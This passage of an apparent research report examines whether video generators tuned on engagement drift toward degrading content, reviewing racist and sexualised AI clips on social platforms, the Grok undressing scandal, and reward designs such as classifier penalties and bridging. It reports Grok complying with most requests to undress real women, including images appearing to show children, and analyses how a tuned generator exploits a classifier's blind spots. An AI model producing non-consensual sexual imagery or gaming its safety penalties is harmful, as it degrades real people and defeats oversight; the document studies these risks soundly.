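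Five of the ten accounts that posted most often during the month sexualised women or girls, but none of the ten most-viewed accounts fell into the "female body" category. Toddlers, animals, cartoons and clickbait stories dominated the most-viewed list. Among the ten busiest accounts, the five that sexualised women or girls averaged about 18,600 views a post, weighted by the number of posts, and the other five averaged about 20,100. With so few accounts, the comparison is rough and the two figures are effectively the same, so sexualisation gave these operators no obvious advantage in views.

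Operators may keep making these clips partly because they cost little to generate. Stanusch and colleagues estimate that 10,289 of the videos cost between $8,100 and $25,800 in total, or at most about $2.50 each. Some accounts also pose as human influencers to attract sponsors, who may care more about a loyal following than about total views. Views bring in less money than operators hope, because TikTok's main payment scheme requires videos of at least a minute. Most of these clips last five to eight seconds, and only 13% qualified. Operators may therefore be following a number other than the view counts researchers can see.

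### Racist clips made for money

Stanusch and colleagues found eight accounts that specialised in an antisemitic trend in which AI-generated Orthodox Jews claim that one place after another was promised to them. Other accounts posted clips of invented migrants who boast of abusing welfare or taking jobs. The characters voice the stereotypes about their own group, so the maker doesn't need to use slurs.

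Two of the accounts they considered most problematic, which posted anti-immigrant material and false news, averaged about 64,000 and 77,000 views per video, compared with about 103,000 for all posts in the sample. A few very popular posts raise that overall average, so these accounts may well have done better than a typical one, but they were not unusually successful for AI clips in general.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) covers only hateful AI videos, which had almost 8.5 million views in total. The most popular in this small set, with nearly 4 million views, is a humiliating joke in which a white man with a megaphone tells South Asian people in a small boat that they can come in only if they promise to wear deodorant. A video of soldiers on a beach firing at a dinghy had almost half a million. Eleven accounts that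 had posted racist AI videos also had active listings on TikTok Shop, where creators earn commission on products, and three of them had made sales.

A hateful clip may reflect its maker's views as well as its audience's tastes. The case that best separates the two is a man in Pakistan, described in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026). He ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers. One of his AI videos showed the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Islamic dress, praising "our precious criminals and rape gangs". He also ran pages of Quran verses, and told reporters that a single Facebook page earned him about $1,500 a month.

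He said his English was too poor to understand the posts: "I just knew that I was getting views and what else do I want?" The reporters doubt that he could have missed all the visual clues. But even if he understood everything, he had no apparent wish to spread contempt for Muslims, so he was most likely motivated by the audience and the payments. He may not have discovered the formula himself, because he had paid other creators to teach him how to make money. He now teaches students of his own, and successful formats can spread that way too.

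*Hate for profit* (2025), a report by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, describes a larger business of this kind. ISD identified 128 Facebook pages and groups run from Sri Lanka, with a combined audience of 1.6 million. More than 90% of them posted about migration to Britain, and those posts were overwhelmingly hostile. One page had belonged to a Mexican church before it abruptly switched to AI-generated anti-migrant material. The man who apparently ran the network asked collaborators to report their reach, and his online academy taught that political subjects had the best chance of going viral quickly. A few of the pages also posted in favour of immigration, which suggests he cared about the traffic and not the cause.

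The network's biggest hits were less degrading than some of its other posts. Its most popular post, with 8.3 million views, showed pictures of an anti-migrant rally with the caption "Britain is awake". Its most popular AI image showed soldiers on the cliffs of Dover, with a question about whether the military should secure the borders. Both appeal to hostility toward migrants, but neither shows a migrant, at least as ISD describes them. Other posts called Islam "a cancer" or showed dark-skinned Muslim men leering at a white woman on a bus. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's newsletter describes pages that alternate similarly vicious material with nostalgia for an imagined all-white past. Operators can evidently make money from people's pride in their own group as well as from their contempt for another.

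DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) found Sri Lankan pages using much the same approach to stir up British anger about energy policy. Anger about oil drilling doesn't have to demean anyone, so operators who learn that anger is profitable may move away from degrading portrayals as easily as toward them.

Sometimes much of the contempt comes from the audience. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes fake scenes of American immigration officers at work. In one, a mother screams as officers take her away from her baby. Commenters wrote "Take the baby too", though with a different caption and audience the clip could be a protest against deportation. A comment count doesn't distinguish pity from contempt, so a company that tuned a generator on it would reward both.

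The timing of these clips suggests that they may have multiplied because they had suddenly become easy to make, whether or not they did better than other videos. Media Matters identified a run of anti-Black videos on TikTok, including some that used images of monkeys, after Google released its video generator Veo 3 in May 2025. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) gives a later example, in which fake Black women talked about abusing their food benefits during a government shutdown, a stereotype much older than any video generator.

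### Sexual clips used as bait

In October 2026, Dupré reported in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* that TikTok users had altered footage of real arrests. The originals seem to come from reality television. In the altered versions, police officers kiss and grope the people they are arresting, mostly women, many in handcuffs. Some of the victims appear to smile.

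These clips degrade identifiable people by any of the accounts discussed earlier. They treat a frightened woman as a thing for officers and viewers to use, and the added smile makes her seem to welcome it. Copyleaks, which found the clips, sells software for detecting AI content. Dupré reports that the makers put the fake groping before a longer, genuine arrest video, apparently to get viewers to watch to the end.

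Of these cases, that arrangement comes closest to tuning on watch time, because the degrading part seems to be there to hold attention for what follows. It shows what the makers expected to work. Testing whether it did would require comparing the same arrest videos with and without the fake opening, and Dupré gives no such figures.

*Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Dupré, 2026), published in early November, described many Facebook accounts devoted to AI clips of older male coaches touching young female athletes inappropriately. Some of the athletes looked like teenagers, and they reacted as if the abuse were normal. When users reported the videos, Meta replied that they didn't break its rules, but it reversed that decision after Dupré followed up. The athletes seem to be invented, but the clips demean real girls in those sports by presenting their abuse as something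 they enjoy.

### Courtroom villains and talking fruit

Invented people appear most often in stories, and court cases make suitable stories because they have a culprit, a judge and a punishment. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified 24 YouTube channels that mainly post AI-generated courtroom, legal or police-camera videos. Together, the channels had more than 1.7 billion views. Indicator judged that the fabricated scenes were meant to provoke rage or exploit sympathy.

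Courthouse News Service's *Generative justice* (2026) describes several AI-generated courtroom videos. In one, a judge sentences a huge man in restraints to 6,700 years in prison. In another, a teenage offender laughs while the victim's family weeps. In a third, the courtroom cheers as a judge dismisses the case against a woman who saved her neighbour's children. Many of the videos have racial overtones. In *Prebunk*, the fact-checker Sarah Thompson (2026) describes exaggerated villains who may be meant to enrage people through stereotypes about who commits certain crimes.

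The villains fit the research on gloating, in which people mocked misfortune more when it seemed deserved. A teenager who laughs seems to deserve the sentence, so viewers feel free to enjoy it. Lead Stories (2025) found a version for a political audience, in which a judge jails a purple-haired protester for attacking an officer with a metal bin.

Other clips involve no crime. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, examined videos in which judges throw women out of court because of their clothes. The humiliation is the whole plot, as it is for the jeered waiter. The same creators had posted several versions with the same script, as operators do when they think a plot works.

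*Fruit Love Island* is a TikTok series modelled on the television dating show, with talking fruit as contestants, including cherries, pineapples and a banana called Bananito. According to DesignRush's *TikTok Series 'Fruit Love Island' Reveals AI Risk After 300M Views*, the series reached 300 million views in nine days in March 2026. Many other accounts made soap operas about adultery and betrayal with fruit characters.

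Riccio (2026), in *I Was Scrolling and Then I Saw a Pregnant Strawberry*, analysed 137 such videos from 61 Instagram accounts. Of these, 73.7% portrayed a main female character negatively and 33.6% portrayed a main male character negatively. Some of the women cheated, schemed for money or abandoned their children. Others did nothing wrong but were shamed for their weight, their periods or their supposed stupidity. About 43 of the videos involved a pregnancy, and in roughly 28 of those the baby's appearance revealed an affair, as when a strawberry gives birth to an aubergine. Riccio connects this plot to old fears about racial mixing.

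A single strawberry character who cheats doesn't degrade women, since adultery is a common soap opera plot. The imbalance across 137 videos is harder to excuse, but a filter might miss it. Riccio argues that the soft, rounded style makes violence and contempt seem harmless, and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, makes the same point about videos in which fruit and vegetables butcher each other.

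None of this shows that humiliation outperforms other plots. Riccio saved what Instagram recommended to one person who had already shown an interest, and did not record view counts. Soaps about wicked women might be common because they do well, because creators copy each other, or because language models tend to write such plots when asked for a melodrama. Anyone with access to the view counts could start by comparing episodes that shame a character with other episodes from the same account.

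### What platforms remove

Most platforms handle these clips under their existing rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found eight platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, that explicitly apply their rules for users' posts to AI-generated ones. TikTok's written rules also prohibit misleading AI content that shows a public figure being degraded or harassed.

Platforms often acted after a journalist contacted them. TikTok removed 23 racist videos after hearing from the Bureau, and took down the altered arrest videos that Dupré flagged. Meta deleted Britain Today only after reporters alerted the company to it. TikTok told the Bureau that it removes 99% of violating content before any user reports it, but that figure can't include violations that nobody has noticed, which are the ones at issue here.

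Removing an account late does little to stop its operator from selecting for clips that draw views. One of the two accounts that posted anti-immigrant material and false news had collected more than 85 million views by mid-September 2025, a month before it disappeared. Its operator had plenty of time to see which clips were popular, and had other accounts where they could repeat them. Removal can still end a project, as when the creator of *Fruit Love Island* gave up after mass reporting brought down 12 of its 22 episodes. Those removals depended on viewers' complaints, not on how degrading the episodes were.

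Platforms could also stop paying creators for degrading content. Meta's rules say that polarising or inflammatory content about immigration may earn less or nothing, but ISD found that Meta enforced this poorly. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes companies funding mass-produced AI content through creator payments while promising to contain it with labels and filters. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in January 2026 that the company would crack down on low-quality, repetitive AI videos, but this would presumably not affect a well-made, original video that humiliates someone.

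### Grok and "user active seconds"

A company can also follow the numbers by changing what it lets its generator do. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into X. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people said that in 2025 Musk repeatedly championed a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to Grok. This measure is close to the imagined company's watch time.

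Over the same period, xAI loosened its limits on sexual material. It had told several teams to skip such material when labelling data, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it, but it had dropped that policy by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-made nudes. That person often saw users ask Grok to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The company also released flirtatious AI companions with written instructions to keep users talking.

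In December 2025 xAI added Grok's photo-editing tools to X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph. Users then asked for sexualised pictures of real women, including requests to put them in tiny bikinis or splatter their faces with whipped cream. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, or about three a second. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

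"Sexualised" is only a proxy for "degrading", and the 3 million pictures may include some of invented or consenting adults. But the typical complaint was about a stranger undressing a real woman in a picture without her consent. Courthouse News Service reports that people also used Grok to undress Renee Nicole Good in pictures after immigration officers killed her in Minnesota in January.

Grok illustrates pressure on the safeguards. Users requested these images, so they aren't drift in the sense used here, and no source shows that xAI trained the model on engagement. Tuning can only amplify what a generator can make and its safeguards allow, and a company that wants more of its users' time may decide to widen that range. The former employees' accounts and the timing suggest that xAI did this. But Musk had wanted an edgy chatbot from the beginning and might have relaxed the rules without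 any new metric. Neither he nor xAI responded to the reporters' detailed questions.

Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings during the scandal. The scandal was worldwide news, so some people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity, and downloads don't show how long people used it. But a company judging the episode by its usage figures would have seen little reason to regret it.

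The restraints came from outside the company, after most of the damage was done. By early February 2026, California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission had opened investigations. xAI limited image generation to paying users, which critics described as charging for abuse. X promised to block pictures of real people in revealing clothes wherever the law forbids them, and said xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such pictures in the app, so at that point a woman's protection depended partly on where the person altering her photograph lived.

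The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the law defines intimate images as ones that show nudity or sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it.

### What would show that audiences select for degradation

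Reporters who look for racist clips will find them, and these cases became news because they were bad. They can therefore make such clips seem more common than they are. TikTok has said that it hosts 1.3 billion videos labelled as AI-generated, so the 23 videos it removed for the Bureau can't show whether degrading portrayals are common or becoming more so. Moderation can have the opposite effect, because it can delete the worst accounts before anyone counts them. By the time Stanusch and colleagues classified their 354 accounts, 35 had no posts they could view.

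A better study would compare what operators make before and after a hit. Researchers could define a hit as a post with at least ten times an account's usual views, then have judges who can't see the view counts classify the 30 posts before it and the 30 after. If degrading portrayals rose from 5% to 15% of posts after a degrading hit but stayed at 5% after a harmless one, that would show that operators copy their successes.

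Operators would copy harmless hits as eagerly as degrading ones, so copying alone wouldn't produce a drift toward degradation. The researchers would also need to know how often each kind of post becomes a hit. If one in 50 degrading posts does and only one in 100 harmless posts does, copying will tend to increase the degrading share, and it will tend to reduce that share if the rates are reversed.

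News events complicate the comparison. A riot might prompt hundreds of operators to make anti-migrant clips in the same week, whether or not they had just had a hit, so the researchers should compare each account that had a hit with one that posted similar material but had no hit at the time. They should also save every clip on the day it appears, in case the operator or the platform deletes it.

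AI Forensics already has some of what this would require and offers its data on request. The 67 accounts that tried a range of subjects would be the place to start, because an operator who posts only talking cats has no mix of subjects that could shift.

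## Rewards that would count against degradation

A company that tunes a generator chooses how clips are scored, so it could choose a method that gives degrading clips lower scores. The argument's fourth premise, that nothing in or around the reward cancels the advantage of degrading clips, is therefore partly a guess about what companies will choose. It also depends on whether the remedies work. Researchers have tested most remedies only by reordering or hiding social media posts written by people, and they have measured stand-ins for degradation such as toxicity, outrage and feelings about political opponents.

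### Asking viewers

The imagined company could tune on what viewers think of a clip afterwards instead of on watch time. It might ask one viewer in 200 whether they were glad to have seen the clip, then train a reward model to predict the answers. Someone who winced at the jeering restaurant but kept watching would then lower the clip's score by answering no.

A reward based on satisfaction would help if people regret some of the attention they give to degrading clips. In *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), one of the researchers describes their experiment with 4,120 people, which suggests that people regret some of the attention they give to toxic posts. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want to read similar posts in a later task. By this measure,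 some toxic posts made people worse off and others didn't. A reward based on satisfaction might therefore remove only part of degrading clips' advantage.

Viewers could also state their preferences in advance. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users of X choose how much weight a feed should give to values such as caring, novelty and dominance. A language model identified the values in each post, and the feed ranked posts by their weighted scores. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell this feed from X's usual one without labels, though this became harder when they had changed several values at once. The two orderings had an average correlation of 0.06, so ranking by stated values produced an order almost unrelated to X's. But a feed that matches its user's values can still be bad for other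 people. If a user gives extra weight to dominance, for example, the feed might show more posts that express contempt for others.

A third option is to reward clips that keep people coming back over weeks or months. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), engineers at the video platform Kuaishou, seem to have had a similar aim in *HGenPush*. They argue that a click mainly shows initial interest, not satisfaction. They trained the system that chooses videos for push notifications on rewards drawn from users' feedback, and the number of people using Kuaishou each day rose by 0.181%. They also redesigned much of the system at the same time, so the new reward may explain only part of the increase.

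Retention is hard to use as a reward for individual clips. Someone who watches 100 clips a day sees 3,000 in a month, so her decision to stay or leave reveals very little about the clip with the waiter.

All three options have a more basic weakness because they rely on the viewer's opinion and not that of the person in the clip. Asking viewers can help, since a Twitter feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from stated preferences contained less hostility toward opposing groups. But a viewer who is glad to have watched a waiter's humiliation would still give the clip the top rating.

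### Penalties, filters and what they miss

The company could penalise degradation directly by training a classifier to recognise degrading clips and subtracting points from any clip the classifier flags. It could also limit the share of flagged clips to, say, 1%, and raise the penalty until the share fell below that limit. Kuaishou's reward for video advertisements already does something similar for picture and sound quality.

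If degrading clips have an advantage of D, a penalty of D applied by a perfect classifier would cancel it, and tuning would leave their share unchanged. A larger penalty would reduce their share.

Real classifiers miss some degrading clips, and tuning makes those clips more common. Suppose again that 2% of clips are degrading at the start and that D/b, the advantage divided by the weight of the KL penalty, is 5. Without a filter, tuning raises the degrading share to 75%. Now suppose a filter removes 90% of degrading clips. Without tuning, that would leave 0.2%. But the missed clips keep their full advantage, so tuning multiplies their odds by 148, from about 0.2:98 to about 30:98, which is a share of 23%.

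| Degrading clips the filter catches | Share left at D/b = 3 | Share left at D/b = 5 | Share left at D/b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 75% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 4% | 23% | 98% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 3% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 31% |

*These figures assume that no other kind of clip has an advantage.*

At a D/b of 5, the filter would have to catch more than 99% of degrading clips to bring their share back to 2%. A harsher penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it never applies to clips the classifier misses. Even an enormous penalty would leave the share at 23%.

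The example assumes that the filter keeps missing the same kinds of clip. Classifiers do tend to miss some kinds consistently, such as polite contempt or ridicule without words, and tuning would push the generator towards them. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered their chatbot's training data, the chatbot replaced one fault with another. If the filter instead missed clips at random, and blocked clips earned an ordinary clip's reward during training, each kind of degrading clip would get its advantage only one time in ten. Tuning would then favour degrading clips only slightly, and they would make up about 0.3% of published clips.

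The company can shrink these blind spots by having people check published clips and retraining the classifier on the ones it missed. If the new version caught nine-tenths of the clips that the old one let through, it would catch 99% in total and the share would fall to 3%. The generator would then drift toward the new blind spots, so the company would have to repeat the checks for as long as it kept tuning.

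A classifier also flags clips that degrade nobody. If it flags 5% of harmless clips, at the start it flags 4.9 harmless clips for every 1.8 degrading ones, so nearly three-quarters of the penalties fall on harmless clips. Those mistakes may hurt the people the penalty is meant to protect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point to earlier research in which members of minority groups said that platforms had mistaken their posts about racism for hate speech. A generator tuned on such errors might learn to leave racism out of its stories altogether.

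### The cost in engagement

Companies have less reason to penalise hostile material if it keeps people on the platform. Two field experiments used a browser extension to change people's own feeds and estimated what companies would lose by penalising this material.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 American users of X for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

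In one part of the study, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. Their feelings toward the other party became 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than a comparison group's. In the other part, the extension put more hostile posts in the feed, and feelings became 2.5 points colder. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness while browsing, but the difference was gone by the final survey.

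The engagement results changed between versions of the paper. The first version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reported no statistically clear effect on time spent, likes or reposts. People with less hostile feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group, but the difference could have been due to chance. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version reports that people with less hostile feeds did spend less time on X and like fewer posts. Most likely, less hostile feeds reduced engagement slightly, but the first analysis couldn't distinguish the reduction from noise.

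The first version also reports that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than milder ones. This result bears on the argument's first premise. A generator tuned on X's engagement might therefore learn to produce political content without learning to make it hostile.

The other experiment found a clearer drop in engagement. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, researchers hid toxic posts and comments from some of the 742 people who had installed their extension for Facebook, X and YouTube. ProMarket reports that these people spent about 9% less time on Facebook. Some of that time went to other sites, such as Reddit. A combined measure of engagement across the three platforms fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations. Their paper, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, concludes that platforms face a trade-off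 between curbing toxicity and increasing engagement.

Piccardi and colleagues moved down only posts with several signs of political hostility, and people could still scroll to them. The toxicity experiment hid anything that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, so it must have hidden a lot that most users wouldn't have minded. A company that penalised only clear humiliation might lose less than 9%.

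Penalizing degrading content might also reduce engagement less for a generator than for a feed. A platform that hides a toxic post can only replace it with something else people have written. The imagined company could replace the clip of the jeering restaurant with one of the waiter's near miss, then tune the new clip until it held viewers as long. This is a reason for optimism about penalties on generators, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

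### Approval from people who disagree

A bridging reward favours items that people on different sides both like. Suppose 80% of one party's supporters approve of a clip mocking the other party's voters, but only 10% of those voters do. Another clip gets 40% approval from each side. The mocking clip has the higher average approval, 45% against 40%. If the reward is the lower of the two approval rates, the other clip scores higher, 40% against 10%.

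The largest test of this idea is a six-month experiment around the 2024 American election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. The alternative closest to a bridging reward, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.

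Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 points out of 100. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mostly because of two alternatives that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

Neither Diverse Approval on its own nor a feed that promoted compassion, curiosity and reasoning had a clear effect on feelings about the parties. Diverse Approval was also the only alternative that seemed to reduce time on X. When the researchers changed the second feed to also move insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage down, it did have a clear effect on those feelings, although the difference between the two versions could be chance. This is modest evidence that a bridging reward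 works better with a penalty.

Bridging between Republicans and Democrats would do little for the waiter, because both might enjoy his humiliation equally. The reward would have to depend on approval from the group portrayed. In the earlier example, 98 viewers watched the restaurant clip for two extra seconds and two former waiters left ten seconds early. If the company averaged each group separately and weighted the groups equally, the clip would score +2 among the 98 viewers and −10 among the former waiters, for an average of −4. Tuning would then make such clips rarer.

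No published experiment appears to have tuned a generator this way, and doing so would be difficult. The company would have to know which viewers have waited tables, belong to a particular religion or use a wheelchair, and many people would rather not tell it. With paid panels, it wouldn't need to collect this information from everyone, but a panel of 20 can't represent every waiter, and its members will disagree. The method also works only for groups, because other women's approval of a sexual fake of a real woman can't replace her consent.

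### Less weight for extreme users

A small group of very active users can supply most of an engagement signal. Some of the young adults Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that highly opinionated people pushed divisive posts up everyone's feed by interacting more.

William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tested a remedy on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

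Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed throughout. After the election, users of the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The engagement feed didn't noticeably change how often people posted, liked or shared.

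It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reducing the reach of extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says that the third feed made no judgement about content and only evened out whose voices people heard. But Northwestern University's account says that the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, which is a penalty of the kind already discussed. The experiment therefore supports the two measures in combination. Its researchers acknowledge that it was limited because Bluesky's users lean left and the test lasted only two months.

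A few very active viewers may have an outsized influence on a generator, even though it has no extreme posters to downrank. Suppose 20 of 1,000 viewers share 30 clips a day each and the other 980 share one clip every five days. The 20 make about three-quarters of all shares. If the company gave every viewer's shares the same total weight, the influence of those 20 would fall to 2%. Equal weighting might matter a good deal for shares, which seem to reward hostility more reliably than other signals do. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in a study of Bluesky engaged with toxic posts, and small groups did most of the posting and most of the engaging.

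Weighting all viewers equally would make less difference when the reward is watch time, because nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day. It would make no difference to a generator that adapts to each viewer separately, because someone who lingers on cruelty would be the only viewer whose behavior counted. It also wouldn't help if ordinary viewers enjoy the degrading clip.

Limiting how much the most active users count could backfire, because those users may include the people a clip demeans. A waiter who reports every clip of a restaurant jeering at a waiter would look like an extreme user. The company could limit the weight of approval without limiting complaints. But then an organised group could use complaints to remove clips it disliked, as may have happened to *Fruit Love Island*.

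### Tuning less

The size of the drift depends on D/b, so the company could reduce it by strengthening the KL penalty without changing the reward. At a D/b of 1, the degrading share rises from 2% to 5% instead of to 75%. Picking the best of a few clips instead of retraining the generator would also limit the drift.

Such limits don't require anyone to define or recognise degradation, so they apply to wordless ridicule and polite contempt as much as to slurs. But they need a fixed reference model, because a penalty measured from each night's new generator only slows the drift.

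The objection to tuning less is that it gives up the benefits along with the harm. In the earlier example with suspense as a rival, suspenseful clips would make up 67% of the feed at a D/b of 5, but only 6% at a D/b of 1. That loss would hurt a company competing for viewers, and the company might weaken the penalty as soon as a competitor's feed became more gripping. Tuning less also doesn't reduce the 2% present at the start.

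### Tuning on reasons

If degrading clips do well mainly because they are also funny or suspenseful, the company could reward those qualities instead of whole clips. It would need sets of clips that differ in one respect, like the three versions of the waiter's walk across the restaurant. Suppose suspense turned out to add three seconds of watch time, surprise two and jeering one. The company could then reward suspense and surprise but not jeering. The cruel and kind versions of the same scene would earn equal rewards, so tuning would not change the ratio between them.

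*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest working system, which rewrites news headlines. The paper lists ten devices that make people click and describes an acceptable and an excessive use of each. For example, telling readers part of a story can invite their interest, but holding back the essential facts is clickbait. While a language model writes the headline, two smaller models adjust the odds of each next word. One lowers the odds of words that seem to be turning the headline into clickbait, and the other raises the odds of words that strengthen a device the editor has chosen.

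To train the two guides, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini exaggerate neutral Reuters headlines with up to three devices at a time. Neither guide learned from readers' clicks, so the system relies on the researchers' theory of why people click. The artificial examples are also imperfect. When the model was told to use an emotional trigger on a headline about a Swiss broadcasting fee, it wrote "What remains hidden about Switzerland's public broadcaster fee debate", which withholds information and isn't especially emotional.

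Aperstein and colleagues treat clickbait as too much of something legitimate. This fits exaggeration better than degradation, because a little curiosity can improve a headline, whereas contempt is objectionable even in small amounts. The company would want to remove all the jeering from degrading clips but keep the suspense.

No published system appears to learn from an audience why it preferred some items and then reward only the acceptable reasons. El and Zou's text feedback method comes closest, since it trained models to predict what simulated audience members thought. Compared with training models only to imitate the preferred items, it led to slightly more disinformation in one model's social media posts and slightly less in the other's. But El and Zou never told the models to disregard any of the reasons, so their results are weak evidence about whether rewarding only acceptable reasons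 would work.

It is also hard to tell why viewers keep watching. If nearly every suspenseful clip in the company's data ends with people jeering, the company can't tell from that data whether the suspense or the jeering held viewers. A reward for suspense would then also reward cruelty by an unknown amount. Asking viewers wouldn't reliably solve this, since people who enjoyed a humiliation may say that they liked the music. And if the matched clips showed that viewers mostly stayed for the humiliation, the company would have to accept less viewing time or find something else to hold viewers.

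### Satire, paternalism, blandness and echo chambers

**Satire.** A classifier that can't distinguish a president drawn as a greedy pig from one drawn as an ape may train a generator to avoid depicting presidents. Requiring several signs before a penalty applies, as Piccardi and colleagues did, would protect a cartoon that is merely harsh. The company could also apply the penalty only to clips it makes for the feed, so that a user who asks for a rude cartoon of the president still gets one. A reward based on the approval of the group portrayed shouldn't let politicians veto jokes about their conduct in office. The panel would judge whether a clip demeans people for what they are. Even with these precautions, the feed would lose some good jokes, because judges disagree about borderline satire and a classifier trained on their judgements will also be inconsistent.

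One objection is paternalism, since nobody appointed the company to improve its viewers' taste. Chenyan Jia, who co-led the study by Piccardi's team, said in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that a related worry, about censorship, led them to remove nothing. A company that tunes a generator can't offer the same reassurance, because viewers can't scroll down to a clip that was never made. Giving users control is a better answer, and Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) suggests that people might one day run tools like the team's themselves.

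Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, but a penalty on degrading clips mainly protects the people shown in them. A viewer who agrees in her settings to watch a humiliation can't consent for the person humiliated. The charge of paternalism is stronger against rewards meant to make viewers calmer or better informed. It also applies weakly to watch time, because a company that tunes on watch time has already decided for its viewers what the feed is for.

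**Blandness.** A reward that punishes anything somebody dislikes might leave only bland media. Two results count against this. People with the less toxic feed on Bluesky enjoyed the platform more, and people in the experiment by Stray and colleagues spent extra seconds on X. MySky, a Bluesky feed that favours constructive posts, had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that anger and strong disagreement can count as constructive there. But MySky's users chose the feed, so their number doesn't show what most people would enjoy.

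There is also contrary evidence. Diverse Approval reduced time on X, and the small model that Krishnan and Evans trained began producing bare headlines because they were a safe way to avoid penalties. The risk of such results seems greatest when a reward requires everyone's approval or when penalties are heavy and numerous. A single penalty for degrading people leaves a lot of other material to compete with.

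**Echo chambers.** Rewards based on stated preference could give viewers a feed that flatters their own side, and the simulated Twitter feed may also have favoured posts that users already agreed with. This is less of a concern with the alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested, since participants became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. A company could also combine the two approaches by ranking on stated preference and penalising contempt for any group shown.

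### From reordering posts to making clips

Nearly all the favourable results above come from ranking. The experiments on Bluesky and X, the value-based feed and the bridging algorithms all selected or reordered existing posts. Only the headline system and ByteDance's advertising videos involved generation. The headline system learned from artificial examples. For the videos, applying human standards lost few predicted clicks, but those standards didn't cover dignity.

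Results may not even carry over from one feed to another. In a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". A generator differs from a feed even more, mainly because tuning can teach it to exploit a classifier's mistakes. A feed that penalises toxic posts will miss some, but the people who wrote them usually don't know which ones it missed or why. A tuned generator gets a reward for every toxic clip the classifier misses, so it learns to make more of them. The participants in the ranking experiments were also a tiny part of each platform's audience, so nobody had much reason to write posts that would get past the new rules.

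That limitation may have hidden some benefits as well. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking gradually changes what people post, because they learn which posts spread. Stray and colleagues expect that if a platform adopted one of their algorithms for everyone, politicians, journalists and other creators would start writing more constructively, and the effect would grow. A generator could respond to a better reward in the same way, and much sooner.

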